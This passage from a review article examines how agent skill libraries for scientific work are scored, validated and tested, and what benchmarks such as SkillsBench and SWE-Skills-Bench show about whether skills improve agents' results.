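K-Dense also scans the library for security problems. The August scan rated 147 skills as safe and produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Of the critical findings, 28 came from rules that flag packages for both reading an environment variable and contacting a network. Any skill that uses a password or key to reach an online service may do both, so K-Dense regards most of these findings as false alarms. However, its manual review covered an earlier scan. Even a clean scan would not be evidence that a skill's science is sound.

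Kassis and colleagues state that none of the automated checks covers whether a skill teaches the right procedure, so people review that. K-Dense describes the review of its own skills as authoring and maintenance rather than validation by specialists in the field. Skills from outside contributors may get less review. A K-Dense skill has therefore probably had more human attention than a SkillFoundry skill, but it may have had less automated testing. Since the two kinds of check detect different faults, the evidence doesn't favour either library overall.

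### SkillCenter's quality score

The skills from SkillCenter's pipeline have no test results, so users have to rely mostly on a quality score from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 assigns the score using a rubric for clarity, accuracy, actionability and grounding in evidence. The same model writes the skills, so the score is closer to self-assessment than to review.

Sha and colleagues report an average score of 3.91, with 82.1% of the skills scoring exactly 4. Their breakdown by source implies that roughly 13.5% scored 3 and 4% scored 5. Two skills picked at random would thus have the same score about 69% of the time, so the score usually wouldn't help a user choose between them.

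Low scores are more informative. The skill made from a program with no README file scored 2, which seems fair. The pipeline is meant to exclude skills that score below 3, which removes about 3% of those it generates. The library still contains 302 skills with lower scores, from early runs that did not fully enforce the threshold.

High SkillCenter scores may reflect writing style. A score of 5 went to 16.1% of skills from GitHub repositories, compared with 1.8% of those from journal papers. Sha and colleagues suggest that the scoring favours the direct, practical style of README files. They also cite known biases of language-model judges, including a preference for their own output. They have no human ratings to compare with the scores, so how well the scores agree with expert opinion is unknown. They plan to have specialists rate 2,000 skills and to collect scores from other models.

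The pipeline also runs a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment. When a model revises a skill, it must support each claimed improvement with a quotation of up to 20 words, and a program searches the source for those exact words. A match makes the claim traceable, but the source may be outdated or wrong, and the skill's advice may go beyond what the quotation supports.

Neither check applies to the existing skills that the team added to the library. Those from GitHub all have the same placeholder instead of a score, while those from the ClawHub marketplace are scored on a different scale. Filtering the whole library by quality therefore mixes three kinds of number.

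### SkillCT and assessment without execution

*SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored 4,098 public skills from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. A program calculates three scores from the text: structural completeness, conciseness, and agreement between the description and the instructions. Four more are based on how language models respond when given the skill and a request. Human judges help score the last two, which are whether the skill's actions fit its stated goal and whether its task has a sensible scope.

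None of the nine scores measures whether the answer is right. For structural completeness, the program looks for 13 features with a total weight of 20. Information on error handling is worth 1.5 and supporting scripts are worth 0.5, even if the information is wrong or the scripts don't work.

The score for robustness across models has a similar limit. Four models receive the same skill and request, and the score is 0.35A + 0.35P + 0.30T, where A is the share of models that give the majority answer on whether the skill applies. P is 1 when all the plans have the same number of steps and falls as the step counts diverge. T is the average overlap in the tools the models select. If all four models answer that the skill applies, plan five steps and select the same tools, the score is 1, even if all four plans leave out the correction for multiple testing.

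The full assessment takes many model runs and some human work, so Sun and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the scores without running the skill. They calculate the three text scores directly. For each of the other six, they average the scores of the eight assessed skills with the most similar wording, giving more weight to closer matches. The method assumes that skills with similar wording tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

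To test this, they held back 820 of the assessed skills and estimated their scores from the remaining 3,278. The table compares the estimates with the full assessment. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and the spread is the standard deviation of the scores across all 4,098 skills.

| Dimension | Rank correlation | Typical error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness across models | 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
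| Stability when the request is reworded | 0.35 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Handling of requests outside the skill's scope | 0.72 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Efficiency | 0.33 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Fit between actions and goal | 0.48 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Scope of the task | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.193 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the estimates reliably approximate the full assessment. The errors are small, but most skills have similar scores, so even a crude guess would be close. For robustness across models and for efficiency, the typical error is about as large as the spread in scores, so giving every skill the average score would have produced errors of about the same size. The estimates are clearly useful only for requests outside a skill's scope, and moderately useful for the two dimensions that involve human judges.

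The comparison with human raters is also mixed. Three people rated 140 skills on all nine dimensions. For how well a skill's description matched its instructions, their average was 0.92 and SkillCT's was 0.57, probably because SkillCT counts shared words while people look at the general meaning. For requests outside the skill's scope, the raters' average was 0.55 and the full assessment's was 0.92. The raters marked skills down for not stating their limits, but the models often refused unsuitable requests anyway. Most of the other averages were closer, but similar averages don't show that people and SkillCT give the same skills high scores.

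The best evidence that SkillCT scores matter is an experiment in which Sun and colleagues repeatedly revised skills to raise their scores. The average task success rate of two models rose from 89.6% to 96.0%, and the average number of steps fell from 7.85 to 6.26. Some of what SkillCT measures is probably useful to an agent. But the experiment didn't compare these skills with ones revised without the scores, so much of the gain could have come from the extra editing. For a scientific skill, a high SkillCT score is best read as a sign that the instructions are clear and consistent.

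### Three tiers of validation for genomics

Corpas and colleagues propose three tiers of validation for genomics skills, based on the consequences of an error. Each tier includes the requirements of the one before it.

| Tier | Intended use | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Exploring hypotheses | Unit tests; tests with empty, malformed and unusual inputs; a researcher reviews all outputs |
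| Benchmarked | Publishable analyses and comparisons of methods | Results on public reference data with confidence intervals; documented failures; independent benchmarking |
| Clinical | Patient care and diagnosis | Validation at independent sites; fixed software versions; full audit trails; regulatory review |

By this standard, even the research tier requires more than a successful run. Shen and colleagues describe controlled inputs for SkillFoundry's tests but don't mention empty or malformed files, so a "verified" label doesn't establish that a skill meets the tier's requirements. The tier also requires a researcher to review the outputs, which no library can certify in advance.

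For the benchmarked tier, Corpas and colleagues give the example of Genome in a Bottle, a set of reference genomes that developers can use to measure how accurately software detects genetic variants. Such data let developers check a skill against answers that its author did not make up. But the data can lose their value if developers keep adjusting their skills until they do well on the same public set. Corpas and colleagues therefore recommend keeping part of the data secret until a system is evaluated, and changing the contents periodically. They apply the same reasoning to clinical validation, where a hospital's data are informative only if nobody used them to tune the system.

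A good result also applies only to the kinds of data in the reference set. Corpas and colleagues argue that a skill that performs very well on people of European ancestry should not count as fully validated if nobody has evaluated it on African or Latin American populations. A "benchmarked" label would hide that gap unless the library also recorded which populations the data covered.

They used the tiers to classify four existing systems, placing each at the highest tier supported by published evidence:

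| System | Tier | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellAtria, for single-cell data | Research, approaching benchmarked | A standardised pipeline that can go from a paper to an analysis reproducibly | Benchmarks on public reference data with confidence intervals |
| AutoBA, for analyses that combine several types of molecular data | Research | Automated code repair; evaluations that also found omitted steps and unsuitable tools | Measured performance on public reference data |
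| Bio-Copilot, for large-scale molecular data | Research, approaching benchmarked | Higher completion rates than general-purpose models on standard workflows | Independent reproduction at several sites |
| ClawBio, a community skill library | Research | Community testing, which found and led to the repair of a skill that accepted empty files | External clinical validation |

No system had fully reached the benchmarked tier. The classification covers only four systems and is based on the judgement of three researchers. One of them, Corpas, created and maintains ClawBio, but they rated two of the other systems slightly higher. Classifying whole systems can also hide differences between their skills. In a library with hundreds of skills, one may have been compared with reference data while another has never run outside its author's computer.

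A verification status is most useful when it applies to an individual skill and lists the checks behind it. Corpas and colleagues want platforms to show the status when an agent is about to run a skill, and to stop agents from using research-grade skills in clinical work unless someone explicitly overrides the restriction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes requiring every skill's manifest to include a verification level (unverified, declared, tested or formal). These levels concern side effects such as deleting files or sending messages, so a skill could reach the highest level and still specify the wrong statistical test.

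## Do extracted skills improve scientific analyses?

In three trials by Shen and colleagues, agents did better on average with SkillFoundry's skills than without them, but the trials were small. In two larger benchmarks of skills from other sources, the average benefit was large in one and close to zero in the other.

### MoSciBench: five to eight more tasks out of 88

In one trial, Shen and colleagues tested skills already in SkillFoundry's library on MoSciBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks from *Towards Multimodal Data-Driven Scientific Discovery Powered by LLM Agents* (Liu, Zeng and Liu, 2026). The tasks come from peer-reviewed studies in six fields, including climate science, population genomics and cheminformatics, and the agent has to combine several kinds of data to test a hypothesis. The agent was Codex, a coding agent, running GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

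They scored the answers in two ways, because MoSciBench's official code and its paper use different scoring rules. Averaged over the six datasets, accuracy rose from 61.19% to 66.73% under the code's rule and from 43.85% to 53.05% under the paper's.

Shen and colleagues report percentages rather than counts, but the counts can be inferred from them. A score of 64.71%, for example, fits 11 correct answers out of 17. The dataset sizes inferred this way range from 13 to 17 tasks and add up to exactly 88, so they are probably right. The table shows the inferred number of correct answers without and with skills.

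| Dataset | Tasks | Code's rule | Paper's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| health spa | 17 | 11 → 13 | 8 → 10 |
| massspecgym | 15 | 6 → 7 | 6 → 7 |
| pop genetics | 13 | 7 → 8 | 4 → 6 |
| nurse stress | 15 | 12 → 12 | 10 → 10 |
| cyclone and terra | 14 each | 18 → 19 | 11 → 14 |
| All | 88 | 54 → 59 | 39 → 47 |

The gains are thus one or two tasks per dataset. Shen and colleagues write that skills improved performance on five of the six datasets. That matches the paper's scoring rule, but under the code's rule only four improved, because cyclone and terra gained only one task between them. The choice of rule also affected the number of correct tasks more than the skills did. Without skills, the agent got 15 more tasks right under the code's rule than under the paper's, whereas adding skills gained five or eight tasks, depending on the rule.

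An agent's answers vary from run to run, so some of the gain could be luck. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 of the 88 tasks, and always gets the same result on the rest. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 20 × 0.25), or about 3.2 tasks. A gain of five tasks would be unremarkable, but chance would be fairly unlikely to produce a gain of eight. The real variation is unknown, because the percentages are consistent with only one run of each task.

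The agent's code ran successfully on every task, with or without skills, so any benefit from the skills must have come from better analysis. Without skills, the agent's answers were wrong on 34 tasks under the scoring code's rule and on 49 under the paper's rule.

It is less clear that the benefit came from the knowledge SkillFoundry extracted. Liu, Zeng and Liu found that light scaffolding of an agent's workflow, without a skill library, raised accuracy on MoSciBench by 5.7% on average. They used different agents, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of SkillFoundry's gain may come from giving the agent any sensible structure to follow. GPT-5.4, which wrote the skills, is also a stronger model than the one that used them. It may have added information from its training to what it extracted from documentation and papers. A comparison with skills that GPT-5.4 wrote without those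 sources would help show how much the extracted knowledge contributed.

### Identifying heart cells

In the other two trials, SkillFoundry built new skills for each task, so they test the pipeline more than the existing library. One task was to identify cell types in a developing human heart. The data came from MERFISH, an imaging method that measures gene activity and records each cell's location in the tissue. The dataset covered 228,635 cells and 238 genes from three samples.

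Shen and colleagues compared three agents: Codex alone, Codex with the new skill, and SpatialAgent, a specialist agent for this kind of data. Codex ran GPT-5.3-Codex in both cases. Because the agents used different labels, the researchers mapped all the labels onto eight major cell types. In the table, coverage is the share of cells that received one of the eight labels.

| Agent | Coverage | Accuracy |
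|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Codex with the skill | 99.2% | 82.9% |
| SpatialAgent | 100.0% | 87.1% |

The skill changed Codex's method. Without it, Codex grouped the cells with k-means, a general-purpose clustering algorithm, and scored each group against sets of marker genes. With it, Codex linked cells with similar gene activity into a network, found clusters in the network, and gave them provisional labels. It then refined the labels with rules and checked them against neighbouring cells. SpatialAgent had an advantage over both versions of Codex because it used an outside reference dataset of cells with known types.

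The meaning of the 14.4-point gain depends on which cells the accuracy figures cover. Shen and colleagues define accuracy as the fraction of cells whose label matches the reference. If that means all cells, Codex alone was right about 68.5 / 81.1 = 84.5% of the cells it labelled, and Codex with the skill was right about 82.9 / 99.2 = 83.6%. The skill would then have made Codex label more cells without making its labels more reliable. But elsewhere they describe accuracy as a property of the assigned labels. If the figures cover only labelled cells, the share of all cells labelled correctly rose from 55.6% to 82.2%, and the labels also became more reliable.

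The definition matters to a biologist because an agent that leaves ambiguous cells unlabelled may be more useful than one that guesses, if a person will check those cells anyway.

The large number of cells is also little evidence of how reliably the skill helps, because Shen and colleagues report one result per agent on one dataset. The cells in a run all depend on the same choice of method, so a second run with a different choice could give a very different score. Counting each cell as a separate test of the skill is the same mistake as treating 300 cells from three mice as 300 replicates.

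### Six runs of scDRS

The remaining trial used scDRS, a method that finds individual cells with unusually high activity in genes that a genome-wide association study has linked to a disease or trait. The trial applied it to a genome-wide association study of human height and a mouse cell atlas. Height is a good test because specialists already expect chondrocytes, the cells that form cartilage, to rank highest.

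SkillFoundry built a skill for the scDRS workflow. Shen and colleagues gave the skill to Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent that had no built-in workflow for scDRS. Biomni ran the analysis three times without the skill and three times with it, and statistical geneticists assessed the results blind.

Each run could earn one point for each of seven requirements: reporting results for individual cells, for cell types and for genes; correcting for multiple testing; ranking chondrocytes first; examining variation within cell types; and returning useful files. The researchers also compared each run's cell scores with those from an expert analysis. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, so zero is an exact match.

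| Run | Skill | Completeness (of 7) | Error | Shen and colleagues' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 3 | 0.16 | Filtering option off |
| 2 | No | 4 | 0.16 | Small departure from the expert pipeline |
| 3 | No | 4 | 0.00 | Exact scores, incomplete analysis |
| 4 | Yes | 6 | 0.06 | Nearly complete |
| 5 | Yes | 7 | 0.00 | Exact scores, all requirements met |
| 6 | Yes | 3 | 0.00 | Exact scores, incomplete reporting |

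The average error fell from 0.11 to 0.02, and average completeness rose from 3.7 to 5.3. According to Shen and colleagues, Biomni without a skill often left out the option that filters the data, so scDRS scored noisy genes that it should have excluded. The program still finishes and returns plausible scores, so a user who didn't know about the option would have little reason to suspect a problem. One line of instructions in a skill can fix this.

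But run 3 matched the expert scores exactly without the skill, so Biomni could sometimes find the right settings by itself. Run 6, which had the skill, also matched the scores but was no more complete than the worst run without the skill. If the skill had no effect, randomly dividing these six results into two groups of three would make the skill group look at least this good one time in five, whether judged by completeness or by error. The filtering option makes a real benefit plausible, but six runs can't establish how large or consistent it is.

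### SkillsBench: large gains from selected skills

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on a much larger scale in *SkillsBench*, a benchmark of 87 tasks in eight domains. Each task comes with skills that people selected for it. The skills must apply to a class of problems and must not contain the answer to the task. A program marks each result, and the agent has to satisfy every check to pass.

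Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a host. Each configuration attempted every task three times without skills and three times with them, making 9,396 runs in total. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

Skills helped most on the 14 natural-science tasks, where scores rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. Software engineering gained 11.6 points, and mathematics and operations research gained 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that skills helped more in science because specialised scientific procedures are less common in training data. That is plausible, but each domain has few tasks, so its result depends heavily on which ones the benchmark includes. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) cites figures from an earlier version of SkillsBench with seven configurations.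 The average gain in that version was about the same, at 16 points, but software engineering gained only 4.5. The largest gain was 51.9 points in healthcare, which is no longer a separate domain.

These results are better evidence of the benefits of good skills than of typical ones. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. Li and colleagues also chose high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Even so, results were worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks.

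Skills that models wrote for themselves did much worse. To test these, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Host and model | Skills people selected | Skills the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
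| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some of the self-written skills contained errors stated as fact, and in other cases the second agent never found the skills. The process also interfered with some runs, so the drop reflects more than the quality of the writing.

The SkillsBench result is a reason for caution about extraction pipelines, because a model writes those skills too. But it doesn't show that extracted skills are harmful, since SkillFoundry searches outside sources and tests the skills it builds, while the agents in SkillsBench worked mainly from the task and what they already knew. If extracted skills help, the sources and tests are the most likely reasons, but nobody has compared the two kinds of skill on the same tasks.

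Skill length may also matter. Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with the most exhaustive skills gained 0.7. The longest skills may have accompanied harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that shortening a skill would improve it. Still, a pipeline that reads entire manuals could easily produce skills that are too long.

### SWE-Skills-Bench: almost no average gain

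*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with skills instead of tasks. It matched each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real code repository. For each skill, a language model wrote ten requirements based on what the skill claims to cover, along with tests to check them. Agents attempted each requirement once with the skill and once without it in each of four configurations, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs.

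Han and colleagues found that agents passed an average of 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them. The test results were identical in 69% of the pairs. Of the 98 skills, four helped, two did harm, and 92 had no statistically significant effect.

Some of those six results may be due to chance, since about five of 98 useless skills could appear to have an effect at the 5% significance level that Han and colleagues used. Two of the six are convincing because their effects were large and went the same way in all four configurations. A skill for Viper, a library that handles configuration settings, raised the score by 17.7 points, and one on asynchronous programming in Python lowered it by 17.0. Ten requirements are too few to detect modest effects, so many of the other 92 skills may have helped or hurt a little.

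The Viper skill worked for much the same reason as the scDRS skill. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, compared with 20 of 40 without it, and wrote their own, less reliable code in the other 20.

SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Han and colleagues did not screen out tasks on which skills made no difference, and their agents already passed most of the checks without skills. They also counted partial success, while SkillsBench requires a complete pass. SWE-Skills-Bench's focus on software engineering can explain only part of the gap, because skills raised scores on software engineering tasks by 11.6 points in SkillsBench. Failure to find the right skill can't explain the gap, since Han and colleagues loaded each skill explicitly.

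The next table compares the trials on a common scale, the normalised gain calculated by Li and colleagues, g = (with − without) / (100 − without). This is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved with skills. The trials use different measures of success, so only large differences in g mean much.

| Trial | Source of the skills | Without | With | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoSciBench, code's rule | Extracted library | 61.2% | 66.7% | 14% |
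| MoSciBench, paper's rule | Extracted library | 43.9% | 53.1% | 16% |
| Heart cells | Extracted for the task | 68.5% | 82.9% | 46% |
| SkillsBench, all tasks | Selected for each task | 33.9% | 50.5% | 25% |
| SkillsBench, natural science | Selected for each task | 42.0% | 70.8% | 50% |
| SWE-Skills-Bench | Public skills | 76.6% | 76.9% | 1% |

Skills that someone built or chose for a specific scientific task closed about half of the gap, compared with about 15% for SkillFoundry's general library on MoSciBench. A close match between skill and task probably explains some of this difference. But a close match isn't enough, because Han and colleagues wrote their requirements to fit the skills and still found almost no gain. The agent must also not already know the procedure that the skill teaches. Agents probably lack the necessary procedure more often in specialised science than in everyday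 programming, which is a reason to expect larger gains from scientific skills than SWE-Skills-Bench alone would suggest.

### Results differ between models

A skill that helps in one configuration of model and coding agent may not help in another. In SWE-Skills-Bench, a skill for the statistics package statsmodels raised the score of the model Kimi K2.6 by 26.5 points in Claude Code but lowered it by 18.6 points in Codex. Its average effect over the four configurations was 0.5 points. Across all 98 skills, the effect in one configuration barely predicted the effect in another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21.

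In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three hosts. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine configurations and hurt others. Random variation between runs would produce some of these reversals, so the true number of such tasks is probably lower.

Evidence from medical research is similar. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), people assessed several models' work on finding biomarkers for a common type of lung cancer. The effect of a package of medical research skills differed from model to model, and the study did not establish that the package consistently helped.

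SkillFoundry's results come from one model on MoSciBench, one model on the heart cells and one agent on scDRS, so they are weak evidence of how much the same skills would help a scientist who uses a different model or host.

### Do newer models gain as much?

All of these trials used models that are now at least a generation behind the best. SkillsBench used the strongest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while SWE-Skills-Bench used smaller or cheaper models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

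Models have since become much better at scientific work without a skill library. In Terminal-Bench's launch results for Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 scientific tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10.5% and the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0%. Snorkel AI's *Science & Research* leaderboard now lists GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, at 68.1%. A model that already solves that many tasks has less room to improve and may know many of the procedures a skill would teach.

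In one case from SWE-Skills-Bench, a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41 points, mainly because it led the agent to install the project's software and run the tests. Without the skill, that agent installed the software for only four of the ten requirements. The skill gave no consistent benefit to the other three configurations, which already installed the software for nine or ten of the requirements without prompting.

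However, stronger models did not generally gain less from skills in SkillsBench. Across its 18 configurations, the correlation between the pass rate without skills and the gain from skills is about −0.03. In the same host, Claude Opus 4.8 gained less than Opus 4.7 (8.4 points versus 11.1), but MiniMax M3 gained more than the weaker M2.7 (23.3 versus 16.8). A model may need a certain level of ability to follow a complicated skill, which would offset some of the effect of stronger models having less room to improve.

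A direct test is under way. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to run 11 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in each of four hosts. The agents will work with no skill, with a skill that a person has chosen, or with a library they must search themselves. Dong and colleagues published the design in November 2026, before they had results.

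The benchmark has four tasks so far, all from practising researchers. One is identifying a crystal from its X-ray diffraction pattern, and another is measuring the structure of a ball of cells from three-dimensional microscope images. With so few tasks, the first results will be better evidence of differences between models than of how skills affect science as a whole. Newer models will probably gain less from skills that teach common practice and keep gaining from skills that contain unusual settings or a laboratory's own conventions, but the size of either effect is unknown.

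### What these trials can't separate

A comparison with and without a skill measures the combined effect of everything in the skill's directory. Any improvement could come from the instructions, the scripts, the worked examples, or the extra text itself, which might prompt the agent to plan more carefully. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control for length, such as irrelevant text of the same size. The medical study recommends a placebo skill for the same reason. The failure of self-written skills in SkillsBench suggests that extra text alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show which part of a good skill improves the results.

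The trials provide even less evidence about the effects of verification and provenance. The skills in SkillFoundry's library had all passed its tests before the MoSciBench trial, so there was no untested group to compare them with. Researchers would have to give agents the same skills before and after repair to measure the effect of testing. They could measure the effect of provenance by removing only the source links from one copy of each skill. In the scDRS trial, an instruction to turn on filtering would presumably have helped Biomni just as much without a status label or a link to its source.

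## Does testing skills before they enter a library make agents more reliable?

An admission gate is the set of checks that a skill must pass before it joins a library. Researchers can measure its effect with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. In the ablations published so far on web searches, simulated housework and proofs about software, agents did worse when researchers removed or weakened the testing. But some of these experiments also changed other parts of the system, and there is little evidence from scientific tasks.

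Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saved programs as skills, is an early example of testing skills before storing them. After each attempt, GPT-4 judged from the agent's state whether it had completed the task, and the program entered the library only if it had. In the 2023 paper that introduced Voyager, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items without this step. However, the step was also used to identify what had gone wrong and to decide when the agent should move on to another task. The experiment removed all three functions at once, so keeping failed programs out of the library may account for only part of the drop.

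### Execution checks and review in HASP

Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, tested two gates separately and together. Their system, HASP, stores each skill as a small program with two functions. One checks whether the skill applies to the agent's next step, and the other changes that step or adds advice. For example, if the agent is about to answer a question without reading any documents, a skill can make it read one first.

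HASP writes new skills based on the agent's failures. An execution gate checks that a skill's code parses, contains both required functions, and returns a valid result without crashing in nine trial calls. In a review gate, GPT-4o scores the skill from 0 to 1 on its concept, trigger, intervention, executability and likely usefulness. The weighted average must be at least 0.60, or 0.75 if the skill addresses a new kind of failure.

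The ablation used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of three sets. The questions require the agent to combine facts from several documents. Liu and colleagues also trained the model on its own best attempts while the library changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Library | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New skills, both gates | 69.0 | 74.0 | 38.0 | 60.3 |
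| No new skills | 69.5 | 72.5 | 36.0 | 59.3 |
| New skills, execution gate only | 61.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 48.8 |
| New skills, review gate only | 59.0 | 57.0 | 25.5 | 47.2 |
| New skills, no gate | 35.5 | 58.0 | 15.5 | 36.3 |

Adding skills with either gate alone worked much better than adding them with no gate. But adding no skills worked better than adding them with only one gate, and almost as well as adding them with both. The gates therefore helped mainly by keeping new skills from doing damage.

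With 600 questions, each average has a standard error of about two points, so the one-point benefit of new skills and the difference between the two single gates could easily be chance. The gaps of 11 points or more are too large to explain that way, but they could still partly reflect luck in training, because each row comes from a single training run.

The two gates miss different faults. The execution gate can admit a skill that runs perfectly but applies in the wrong situations. For example, a skill that sends the agent back to search whenever it proposes a one-word answer would pass all nine trial calls, but it would also interrupt the agent when the correct answer is "Paris". The review gate can admit a skill with a sensible idea and broken code. Liu and colleagues report that such skills cause errors while the agent is working.

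The reviewer's scores also predicted usefulness imperfectly. Among five families of web-search skills, the one with the highest average score, 0.89, raised accuracy the most, by 9.3 points. But the family with the lowest average, 0.80, raised it the second most, by 5.0 points, and a family that averaged 0.84 lowered it by 0.8 points.

The review gate's role in this ablation is also unclear. Liu and colleagues state that the run in the top row used both gates, but elsewhere they write that this training setup never called the reviewing model and that HASP added every skill whose code compiled. The 18 web-search skills they list as accepted all scored at least 0.745, so a threshold of 0.60 would not have rejected any of them. The ablation is reasonable evidence that unfiltered growth can do serious harm, but weak evidence of how much each gate contributes.

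The paper also overstates the harm in claiming that the ungated library left the agent worse off than an untrained agent with no skills. The untrained agent averaged 31.2%, lower than the 36.3% average with the ungated library. It did better on two of the three question sets, though, scoring 39.5% on HotpotQA and 20.0% on MuSiQue.

### Testing while a skill is being written

Tests can also improve a skill before the final decision on whether to admit it. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VeriSkill* for program verification, where software tries to prove that a program meets its specification. In their ablation, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 had to translate C programs into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and add the annotations needed for a proof. They averaged the results over three runs on 100 tasks.

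When the agent fails a training task, VeriSkill checks whether the skill was at fault. If so, it adds a general lesson to the skill and tests the revision on the failures that prompted it and on similar cases not used to write the lesson. It keeps revising until the skill passes or the budget runs out. It then compares the revised skill with the current one on 20 other tasks, and accepts the revision only if the agent completes more proofs successfully and doesn't change what any of the programs do.

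Removing the cycle of testing and revision lowered the success rate from 57.3% to 36.0%, the largest drop in the ablation. The rate fell to 44.3% when VeriSkill attributed every failure to the skill, and to 49.0% when it derived lessons directly from the differences between the agent's work and the reference solutions.

All these versions kept the final gate, so 36.0% is not the success rate for untested skills. Without a skill, the agent succeeded on 14.0% of tasks. Skills tested only at the final gate raised that rate by 22 percentage points, and the earlier testing roughly doubled the gain.

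One reason may be that 20 tasks are too few for a reliable final decision. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at six of them, and the results of the other 14 never change. If the agent attempts each task once with each version, a revision with no real effect will score higher than the current skill 39% of the time. Earlier tests on similar cases give VeriSkill more chances to find a fault.

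Jia and colleagues also compared VeriSkill with skills that a formal-verification expert with seven years of experience had checked or written. Of these skills for verification tools, the one for Dafny lowered the success rate of Opus 4.8 from 14.0% to 7.7%, and the one for VeriFast lowered it from 38.0% to 24.3%. The one for Frama-C raised it slightly, from 56.9% to 58.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, showed the same pattern. An expert can judge whether advice is correct, but it is harder to predict how an agent will use it, so even a skill that an expert has approved should be tested with an agent.

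Skills that a model wrote in one pass, without testing, were also unreliable. With Opus 4.8, they raised the success rate on Dafny to 21.3% but lowered it to 47.1% on Frama-C and 32.0% on VeriFast.

### Checking changes to existing skills

A library can also get worse when someone edits a skill that used to work. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a gate for such edits in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model that learned by trial and error while its library changed.

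Skill-V gives each skill a checklist of behaviour that a program can observe, then uses past episodes to measure how well the checklist predicts success. If a revision changes the checklist, the new checklist must do at least as well as the old one on three measures: how often it disagrees with the actual outcome, what share of successful episodes it rejects, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). Revisions must also keep the skill's original purpose and meet several technical requirements.

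The agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks with the gate and 75.0% without it. These percentages match 61 and 48 successes in 64 test episodes, the number in each validation batch. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes, but the paper gives only one result for each version, so chance in training could explain some of it.

A library that never changed reached 73.4%, which would be one success fewer than the ungated version. As in HASP, changing the library without adequate checks gave little or no benefit over leaving it alone.

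The ungated system made 46 revisions, while the gated system made only 10. Of the ungated revisions, 37 did at least as well as the versions they replaced on all three measures, and 27 met all the gate's requirements. A few bad revisions may have done a lot of damage, but the ungated system also made many more revisions, so the ablation can't separate the benefit of better revisions from that of fewer revisions.

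A revision can also pass Skill-V's test and still be inaccurate. One skill is meant to keep the agent from repeatedly searching places it has already checked. Its original checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck, and so rejected a successful episode. The revised checklist raises the threshold to three. Skill-V accepted this improvement, although the new checklist still rejected two-thirds of the successful episodes used to test it.

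Skill-V's gate applies only to revisions of existing skills. During training, the ALFWorld library grew from 55 entries to 205, and the agent could use the 150 additions even though they had not passed the gate. Skill-V is therefore better evidence for checking edits than for checking new skills.

### Comparing results with and without a skill

Another approach is to admit a skill only if it helps. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, describe a system that has an agent attempt the same tasks with and without a candidate skill. A repair is a task that the agent solves only with the skill, and a regression is a task that it solves only without the skill. For m tasks, the gate accepts the skill if

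repairs − regressions ≥ max(2, 0.05m),

with 0.05m rounded up to a whole number. SkillGen writes up to eight versions of a skill and submits the one with the largest net gain to the gate. If that version fails, the agent works without a skill.

The system tests skills for harm as well as benefit. One rejected skill would have lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate on 150 programming problems from 25.3% to 16.0%. The system also rejected harmful skills for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

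Across eight models and ten test sets, SkillGen improved 50 of the 80 results, left 25 unchanged and made five worse. One of the five was for Llama-3.1-8B on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, where an accepted skill fixed 51 of the 255 tasks but made the model fail 57 that it had solved without the skill. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.1%.

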